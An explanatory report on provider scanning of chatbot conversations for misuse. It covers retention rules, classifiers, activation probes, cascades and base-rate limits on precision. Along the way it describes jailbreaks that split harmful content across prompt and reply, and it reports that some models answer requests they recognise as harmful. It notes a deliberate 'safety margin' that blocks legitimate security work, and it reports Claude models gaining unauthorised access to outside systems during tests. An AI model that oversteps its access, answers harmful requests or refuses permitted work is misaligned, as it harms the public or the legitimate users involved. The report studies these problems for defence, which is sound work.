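# Does Bulk Scanning of Chatbot Conversations Catch Dangerous Misuse?

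## What does it mean to scan chatbot conversations for misuse?

Companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), run automated checks on almost everything users type and much of what the chatbots write back. They do this partly to find people who are preparing something dangerous, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a covert campaign to sway public opinion. The companies also store many conversations, some for days and some for years, and their staff read a portion of them. Bulk scanning means running automated checks on all users' conversations without prior suspicion. A targeted method starts from a reason to look at a particular account, such as a tip, an odd pattern of activity or a location.

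It is hard to establish whether bulk scanning catches dangerous people, because most public information about it comes from the companies that do it. Even independent work relies on their documents. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, by the law professor Christakis (2026), compared the published policies and interfaces of five chatbots, but it was not presented as an audit of the underlying systems. Company documents describe how the systems are supposed to work, which is weaker evidence than a record of how they actually work.

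### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks Claude for a program that copies saved passwords out of other people's browsers.

Claude may decline a request for malicious code because it has been trained to recognise such requests, and this would happen even without scanning. Classifiers are programs that run alongside the model and score text, or a model's internal activity, for signs of a defined kind of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. They must process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) without using too much computing power or disrupting harmless users. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse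 material.

A high score doesn't have to lead to a refusal. Anthropic's system can give Claude extra instructions that steer the answer away from the harmful part, and it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. OpenAI says that on ChatGPT it usually issues a warning or blocks the reply, and bans users only for egregious behaviour. A system can also pass the question to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that this happened in June 2026 when Claude Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer.

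Next, the provider may store the exchange, depending on the customer. Storage allows a second review, which can matter more than the first. A student, a company's security tester and a thief might all request password-stealing code in much the same words, but thirty requests over two weeks, with a list of targets attached, are easier to interpret. For this second review, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and the system then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse at the account level. When Anthropic applied it to Claude's ability to operate a computer, the system produced a list of users for people to review, with enforcement only if the reviewers confirmed a violation. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, similarly focuses on "patterns of threat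 actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

What the company learns about an account can then change how it treats the next message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of a model with advanced hacking skills, describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Monitoring of these accounts uses more context, and the model refuses a wider range of security questions, so it can refuse one person a question that it would answer for another.

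A person then reviews the flagged conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and they dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. For business customers who must accept storage to use Anthropic's strongest models, Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A flag can give a small set of approved reviewers access, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Christakis found that all five services reserve the right to have humans read conversations, and that only Gemini warns users of this in the interface.

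The last step is a ban or, rarely, a call to the police. OpenAI says that it aims to cut off the offender at once, ban the same person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The company notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Those figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they don't measure how many dangerous people the company found.

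### Four practices that debate runs together

"Scanning" may refer to any of four practices. A provider can store everyone's conversations, classify everyone's conversations by running a program over each one, search stored conversations for a specific reason, or collect data only on suspects. It can do any of these without the others, except that it can only search conversations that have been stored.

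Some providers already sell services that classify conversations without storing them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for some business customers, the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's safety systems still evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary form of ZDR for some customers and says that real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

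A company can also store conversations without scanning them for misuse. When a developer lets Gemini use Google Search, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days to produce the results and debug the system, and the developer cannot turn this off. ChatGPT keeps old chats because users want to return to them.

Searching requires stored records, but an ordinary chat history is enough. An investigator who gets a tip about one account can open that account's history even if no classifier has ever scored any users. Anthropic's investigators do something similar when they check outside threat data, such as industry reports, against the company's internal systems.

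Collecting data only on suspects is a familiar police practice. A US government agency can ask Anthropic to preserve data for 90 days, but the request alone does not require the company to disclose anything. OpenAI has a commercial version called Safety Retention. If reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can tell a particular zero data retention (ZDR) customer in writing that a given model no longer qualifies for ZDR. OpenAI may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of the model.

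A company can scan and log conversations differently depending on the model and the customer. Google runs classifiers over the traffic to most of its own models on Google Cloud, its service for businesses, and may store prompts only when the classifiers detect something suspicious. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google also sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and for the strongest of these it logs every prompt and response unless the model's maker has approved an exemption.

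This distinction matters because people keep treating evidence for one practice as evidence for another. If a security firm tells a provider about a server that attackers are using, and investigators find a matching account in the stored logs and the company bans it, that is a good argument for storing and searching logs, but not for having a program read everyone's messages. Similarly, when a classifier cuts off an answer about nerve agents halfway through, that doesn't show that anybody's chats need to stay on a server for two years.

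### What the providers keep

The rules depend heavily on who the customer is. For consumers they are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses mostly reach the models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests, and for them the main documents are OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. As of early December 2026 the periods are these:

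| Provider | Customers | What it keeps, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumers | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Business (API) | Logs for abuse monitoring, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | ZDR | No prompts or responses, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic | Consumers | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the user allows training; flagged chats up to 2 years |
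| Anthropic | Business (API) | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | ZDR | No prompts or responses, by agreement; the strongest models normally require 30 days of storage |
| Google | Consumers | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours for temporary chats or with the "Keep activity" setting off; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Google | Business (Gemini API) | Prompts and responses, 55 days |
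| Google | Business (Google Cloud, ordinary Google models) | Only prompts that need investigation, up to 90 days |
| Google | ZDR (Gemini API) | A log entry without content or identifiers; 30 days of content if the customer uses Google Search or Maps with the model |

The exceptions to the standard retention periods matter at least as much as the periods themselves. Anthropic keeps the scores that its safety classifiers gave a flagged chat for up to seven years, long after the chat itself is deleted. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Turning off "Keep activity" in Gemini shortens storage but doesn't stop the scanning, since Google still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. All three companies also reserve the right to keep data longer for legal or security reasons.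 ZDR is a promise about storage only, so the classifiers still run. OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing versions of ZDR in which the customer holds the stored data.

### How to measure a detector

Four measures describe how well a detector performs, and a hypothetical example illustrates them all. A classifier scans 10,010 conversations, of which 10 are dangerous and 10,000 are harmless. It flags 8 of the dangerous ones and mistakenly flags 100 of the harmless ones.

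Recall is the share of dangerous items that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, here 8 out of 108, or about 7%, so more than nine in ten flagged conversations are harmless. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are dangerous, here about one in a thousand.

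This classifier catches 80% of dangerous conversations and flags only 1% of harmless ones, but 93% of the conversations it flags are harmless. A company could honestly cite the first two figures and a critic the third.

A provider can estimate precision by having people check its flags, but it cannot count the dangerous conversations it missed in real traffic, so published recall figures generally come from tests on prepared examples. Published figures also depend on whether they count messages or accounts. A classifier that misses most of a thief's individual messages may still catch the thief's account, because one flagged message is enough, but this also gives a heavy user with innocent interests many more chances to set off a false alarm.

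### What counts as a success

Return to the request for the password-stealing program, and suppose the system works. What has it achieved?

A scanning system that catches misuse may have blocked a request, identified the user or prevented harm. If it blocks a request for code that steals passwords, the chatbot withholds the code, and the provider need not know who asked. The user can still rephrase, open another account or switch to a model that runs on a home computer. Identifying the user means linking a run of activity to an account and perhaps to a name. This can happen weeks after the chatbot answered every question in full, because analysis of a whole account works on past exchanges. Preventing harm goes further and means that passwords someone would otherwise have stolen stay safe. This requires a user who was serious and capable and had no easy substitute for the chatbot.

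Any of these can occur alone. A block can stop a crime without anyone learning who planned it, and a provider can ban the right person a day after the data was taken. Tests can measure blocking, and case reports can show that a misuser was found. But to argue that scanning prevented harm, a provider usually needs facts from outside the chat, such as a victim's account or a police investigation, which it seldom has.

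We can learn little about bulk scanning from the number of cases alone. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but bulk scanning could have been decisive in nearly all of them or in very few. For every published case, five questions help determine whether scanning was decisive.

1. What was the trigger, meaning whatever first drew the provider's attention? Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds reports from users. Only the detection tools could be bulk scanning, and even they may react to a spike in an account's activity rather than to anything the user wrote. If the company does not state the trigger, the case cannot count for bulk scanning or against it.
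2. How long did the activity run before the provider acted? An afternoon and six months both end in the same sentence about a banned account.
3. What harm did the user do before the ban? If the intrusion had already succeeded, the scanning found a person and prevented, at most, the next intrusion.
4. Did the user come back? OpenAI's efforts to detect new accounts opened by banned users suggest that some of them try. A ban that costs an attacker ten minutes and a new email address is worth much less than one that holds.
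5. Could a targeted method have found the case? This is the hardest of the five, since it asks about a search that nobody ran. If the account was already connected to a known criminal server, a narrow search would probably have been enough. If the only sign of danger lay in the text of an otherwise unremarkable user's messages, then some program had to read those messages without a prior reason to, and the case for bulk scanning is at its strongest.

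## How well do classifiers recognise a dangerous exchange?

A classifier that scans every conversation has to distinguish a thief's request from a student's, even when the wording is nearly the same. On prepared tests, some recent detectors catch more than 90% of dangerous items while flagging about 5% of harmless sessions. The test items were labelled as dangerous or harmless in advance, which nobody has done for real traffic.

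Automated moderation is older than chatbots. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms started by checking posts for particular slurs, then moved to small language models trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples. These models could recognise an insult but often missed sarcasm and coded language. They were also built to detect abusive speech, which is a poor guide to chatbot misuse because a request for help with a break-in can be polite. Developers now mostly build detectors with large language models, by training one as a classifier, asking one for a verdict or reading its internal activity.

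### Trained text classifiers

A trained text classifier is a language model that engineers have retrained solely to score text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known version. Engineers start with a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is acceptable in a field such as chemical weapons. A language model then generates artificial conversations that follow or break the rules, and engineers use these to train a smaller model to estimate how likely a new conversation is to be harmful.

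The engineers must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With a lower threshold, the system catches more dangerous conversations but stops more harmless ones. A recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

Anthropic's original design used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past this pair by making the prompt and the reply each look harmless on its own. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply in the context of the prompt, in small batches as the model writes it, so it can cut an answer off partway through. The new classifier takes about 50% more compute to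 run than the pair did, because a larger model now checks the replies.

### A language model as judge

The second method needs no special training. Engineers give a general-purpose language model the conversation and a written policy, and ask whether the conversation breaks the policy. They can change what the model looks for by editing its instructions.

Classifiers can recognise dangerous exchanges surprisingly well. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared specialised commercial detectors with general models that were asked only whether a question was "harmful or not". The general models did much better. Some of the specialised detectors missed almost all the harmful questions that were asked without any disguise. The test also showed why a separate check is useful, because Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral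 Large answered more than half. Both models are now well out of date, but a model can still recognise that a question is harmful and answer it anyway.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of serving each request. Anthropic has found a way to avoid most of this cost by having Claude judge its own conversations, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so the only extra work is reading the instruction and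 writing a few words.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 picked out 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those the judge considered most urgent. These figures measure agreement with the judge rather than recall, because the judge also misses some dangerous conversations. If it finds 80% of the truly dangerous ones, for example, then agreeing with it 78% of the time could mean finding only about 62% of them. Self-assessment may also catch some that the judge missed, but this comparison would count those as false positives. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

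### Probes that read the model's activations

A language model turns each token of the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about what the text means in context. A probe is a small program that uses these activations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

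p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of harm. To find w and b, engineers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations and adjust both until harmful conversations score high and harmless ones score low.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the model already computes. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as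 well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

A probe produces a score at every token, and engineers have to decide how to combine these scores. If one high score is enough to stop a reply, a single odd word can interrupt a harmless conversation, so Anthropic trains its probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. But one harmful paragraph in a book-length document hardly changes an average over the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretch of text in the input. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

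Each probe works only with the model it was built for, and only someone with access to that model's activations can run it. Most probes also apply a fixed definition of harm, whereas an engineer can rewrite a judge's instructions in minutes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends combining the two approaches when there is computing power to spare. The model first gets a description of what to look for, and a probe then reads the resulting activations. This method needs fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe.

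### Cascades

Providers can combine detectors in a cascade, where a detector that needs little computing power checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kath and colleagues describe the same arrangement on other online platforms, which tend to reserve large language models for posts that smaller models can't interpret.

Anthropic tested such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment alongside the live service. The probe cleared about 94,500 of every 100,000 exchanges and sent the other 5,500 or so to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system combined the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and marked about 50 exchanges for refusal. The combination works better than either detector alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. An oversensitive probe is also acceptable,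 because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's defences against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to provide what its safeguards should block. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

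| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

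The large fall in cost makes it affordable to check every exchange. Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2025 that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19, of a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations.

There is less evidence on security. The final system has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on only one success. At the original system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four. This suggests an improvement over the original system but doesn't measure it very precisely. The difference between the final system's one successful attack and the exchange classifier's two could easily be luck.

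The refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, so false alarms occurred in at most about one exchange in 2,000. The rate doesn't measure recall, since a classifier that missed every weapons question in December 2025 could have had the same refusal rate.

A cascade can introduce misses because the second detector never checks what the first one clears. If the first stage passes on 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. Google's experimental version reduces these misses by having the probe clear a prompt only if its score is very low and flag it only if its score is very high. Anything in between goes to a Gemini model. Kramár and colleagues found that this arrangement missed fewer attacks than the Gemini model did alone, though the uncertainty around the error rates was wide. It used the Gemini model on fewer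 than 10% of prompts, and one version cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to that model.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade for biology first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about biology, then uses a more compute-intensive system to look for danger in those that are. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. OpenAI's approach should be harder to fool with unusual phrasing as long as the topic remains recognisable, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage.

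### The Iris Cyber Probe

The most detailed public test of a detector for cyber misuse comes from the company Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's model Beam. The team designed the probe for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. A trace is the record of one agent session, with the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the commands it ran.

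To get enough examples, the researchers built an automated attacker. They gave it a malicious or harmless objective and a real or simulated computer environment. The attacker then tried to get an AI agent to carry out the objective, and could go back and try another approach if the agent refused. The researchers added traces from deployment and from two outside vendors. A language model divided every trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and worked through a series of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless. The training set contained 52,387 conversations and over a million labelled chunks.

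Iris has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for the current token can depend on what the user said much earlier. This matters in cybersecurity, where a command to overwrite a database might be maintenance or sabotage. In one example, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as part of a routine shutdown. Iris flagged the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, but a judge built on Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, flagged neither.

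The researchers used separate validation data to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless traces. They then tested the detectors on 6,282 new traces, 2,828 of which contained something harmful, and repeated the test with a stricter limit of 1% of harmless traces flagged.

| Result on the test traces | Iris | Kimi K3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
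| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful traces detected, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless traces flagged, 1% setting | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The main result is Iris's 20-point lead over the judge on chunks, but most of that lead disappears when the task is to detect whether a trace contains any harm at all. The chunk result matters more to a provider that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment. If the provider only wants a list of accounts for investigators to review, the judge does almost as well at the 5% setting. Iris has a clearer advantage at 1%, which is closer to what a provider with millions of harmless users would need.

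The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Iris was trained on a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model given only a prompt describing the cyber policy and one attempt per chunk. A judge with more time or special training might do better. Iris's false alarms, though, may be less serious than they look in the table. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in traces that were harmless throughout. The researchers checked some of the flagged chunks in harmful traces, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

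In 795 of the 2,828 harmful traces (28%), the first alert came too late, after the first harmful chunk had passed. Another 168 produced no alert. In the rest, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk or earlier.

With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor, in addition to the four that ran Beam. When it shared those four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Even then, the probe needed little computing compared with running a second large model on every exchange.

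### Why test scores overstate performance in the field

Detectors do best on material that resembles their training data. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92.1% of the harmful traces from Reflection AI's own automated attacker, but only 72.7% of those from deployment. It also wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless deployment traces, compared with 0.2% of harmless artificial ones. At the 5% setting, the detection rates were much closer, at 97.8% for the attacker's traces and 92.5% for those from deployment. In a separate test on isolated questions about hacking techniques rather than long sessions, Iris caught 78.7% of harmful requests at the 5% setting.

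How researchers choose test items can also make the task easier. When the model that labelled the Iris data gave no clear answer about a chunk, the researchers left that chunk out of the scoring. This is sensible if the aim is reliable labels, but a provider can't leave out the ambiguous parts of its traffic.

Tests can also overstate how often a classifier raises false alarms. Many of the harmless traces in the Iris data were deliberately difficult, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary work. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, Iris flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting, or about 18 sessions. The Kimi K3 judge flagged one, although it scored whole sessions and used a separate threshold. Even a 0.56% rate can produce a great many false alarms when a provider scans every user's sessions.

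Another reason for caution is that a determined attacker can try something else when one attempt fails, while a test set stays the same. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adjust to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in their paid programme found a jailbreak that could get all the answers past the cascade of two text classifiers in close to full detail. Experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

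In Reflection AI's test of jailbreaks, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts. When the researchers replayed the attacks with Iris running, only 0.56% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection. But the attacker had never faced Iris, so it had no chance to learn from its alerts. Even so, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one undetected success, and there was at least one for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

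The deepest problem may be the labels, which usually describe what a conversation contains rather than what the user intends to do. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, ranging from prohibited to benign. One of the middle categories, "high-risk dual use", includes writing code to exploit a vulnerability and breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this every day with their clients' permission. Anthropic explains that "what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", meaning who is doing the work and with what authorization. The classifier usually can't verify either, so the company expects to block these requests until it has better ways to give access only to trustworthy users.

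Anthropic also adds a "safety margin" around the requests it most wants to stop. A request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the company knowingly blocks some harmless work. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its network, and the classifier blocks the tester's request for exploit code. This is a correct detection under Anthropic's policy, but a false positive if the aim is to find dangerous people. Conversely, a real attacker might ask only for things that the policy allows, such as help understanding a published vulnerability, or biology work that a provider's classifiers let through by design. A test based on that policy would label those requests harmless, so it would not count the attacker as a miss.

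People and language models also differ on what counts as harmful. Kath and colleagues review research in which human annotators agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. Some language models labelled too little text as abusive, while others, trained with human feedback to be cautious, labelled too much. These studies cover offensive language, not weapons or hacking, but detectors such as Iris also learn from a language model's labels. A high score then means that the detector's labels closely match that model's, including some that are wrong.

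Finally, even an excellent classifier catches nothing when it is turned off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through accounts on which a setting meant for internal use had stopped Claude from blocking dangerous biology requests. The setting also stopped flagged exchanges from being logged, so reviewers never received them. Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts to find any misuse.

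## How many alarms are false when dangerous users are rare?

If dangerous users are rare enough, nearly everyone a good classifier flags is harmless. In the earlier example, one conversation in a thousand was dangerous, and more than nine in ten flags were wrong. People planning a serious attack presumably make up a far smaller share of a popular chatbot's users.

### Working out the precision

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Pick one conversation at random. The chance that it is dangerous and the classifier flags it is b × r. The chance that it is harmless and the classifier flags it anyway is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the dangerous part of all flags:

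precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose users hold a billion conversations a day and one in 10 million is dangerous, or 100 a day. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 95 of the dangerous conversations and about 1,000,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be just under 0.01%, so an investigator who opened flags at random would read about 10,500 harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

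With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the assumed classifier compares well with Iris, which wrongly flagged 0.56% of real coding sessions at its looser setting. If engineers cut the assumed rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, about 10,000 false alarms a day would remain, and precision would rise only to about 0.9%. Better recall would hardly help, because catching every dangerous conversation would add only five true alarms a day. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in every 10.5 million harmless conversations. A provider would struggle to confirm such a rate, because people would have to check tens of millions of conversations to find a handful of errors.

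The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to programs that search network logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. If the detector flags all 20 of those entries and one in 100,000 harmless ones, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless entries, about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do, and doubted that detectors could make false alarms rare enough while still catching most intrusions.

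Axelsson also worried that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. People in the security trade had long known that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, and it was still 200 times higher than the one in the chatbot example. The right figure for a chatbot is at least as uncertain, and it depends heavily on what the provider counts as dangerous. With recall fixed at 95%, precision varies like this:

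| Share of conversations that are dangerous | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

For spam or petty fraud, the top row may be realistic, and bulk scanning can work well with existing classifiers. For biological weapons, the bottom row is probably closer, and may even be too optimistic. A provider could therefore report high precision across all its rules even though almost all its flags for the rarest and worst misuse were false.

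Overall accuracy is no guide either. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99999% of conversations.

### Adding a second check

The usual reply is that nobody acts on the first flag alone. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 of the 95 true alarms and about 10,000 of the million false ones would remain. Precision would rise from about 0.01% to about 0.85%, or one dangerous conversation in every 118 flagged. A third check of the same quality would leave 77 true alarms and 100 false ones, so more than 40% of the remaining flags would be correct. The three checks together would miss 23 of the day's 100 dangerous conversations, but a provider might well accept that.

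The calculation that a few decent checks solve most of the problem assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. In other words, if the first check wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the second is no more likely to flag that conversation than any other harmless one. This is hard to believe, because a security tester's request can look just like a thief's to any reader who has only the words.

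Suppose one in ten of the million false alarms is like this. The second check flags all 100,000 of them again, plus 9,000 (1%) of the other 900,000, which leaves 109,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A third check removes most of the 9,000 but none of the 100,000. Precision then stays below 0.1% however many times a program or a person rereads the same text. To raise it further, the provider needs a different kind of information, such as who the user is or what else the account has done.

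Training can also lead two checks to make the same mistakes, for example if engineers train a classifier on one language model's labels and then use a closely related model to review its flags. A provider can compare the checks' errors to see how much they overlap. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Axelsson's argument and recommends that researchers analyse false alarms as deeply as correct ones.

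Anthropic has run a search on this scale, although it covered the behaviour of AI models rather than users. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, but Claude had been told it was in a simulation. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

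That is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts that reached the second stage. The first stage was looking for a connection to the internet, not for harm, so most of the 9.2 million weren't false alarms in the ordinary sense. The two stages still found incidents at a base rate of roughly one in 120 million transcripts. It helped that Anthropic already knew what a real case looked like, and that the first stage could search for something concrete, like a web address, which is easier to find than a user's intention to hurt someone.

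### Scoring whole accounts

A provider can also count flags per account instead of judging each conversation separately. Suppose the same classifier scans 100 million accounts with 100 conversations each, and 100 of the accounts belong to dangerous users who each have ten dangerous conversations.

If a single flag sends an account to an investigator, about 9.5 million harmless accounts will be sent. Requiring three flags reduces that to about 15,000. Requiring five reduces it to only about seven, and still catches almost all of the 100 dangerous accounts. Even if the classifier recognised only half of the dangerous conversations, the three-flag rule would still catch about 95% of the dangerous accounts.

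These results are much better than those from a second reading of single conversations, but they rest on the same assumption. False alarms do not fall on users at random, since a toxicologist or a crime novelist may set off the classifier week after week. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a user, the five-flag rule flags 10,000 harmless accounts instead of seven, and precision drops from more than 90% to about 1%. An investigator could probably clear many of them quickly, because a long history often makes an innocent purpose obvious, but would still have to read the histories.

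Waiting for more flags also gives a dangerous user more time. Under a five-flag rule, nobody looks at the account until the fifth flagged exchange, and a person who asks only one dangerous question, or opens a new account for each, never reaches the limit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in computer networks, where acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

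### How many false alarms are too many?

That depends on what the provider does with a flag. If acting against a dangerous user brings a benefit B, and acting against a harmless one does harm C, then acting on a flag is worthwhile on average when

precision > C / (B + C)

A wrongly refused answer usually wastes a minute of the user's time and causes some irritation. If stopping a dangerous answer does a million times more good than a mistaken refusal does harm, refusing makes sense even when only one flag in a million is right. The first classifier in the example easily meets that standard. A million mistaken refusals a day would affect only one conversation in a thousand.

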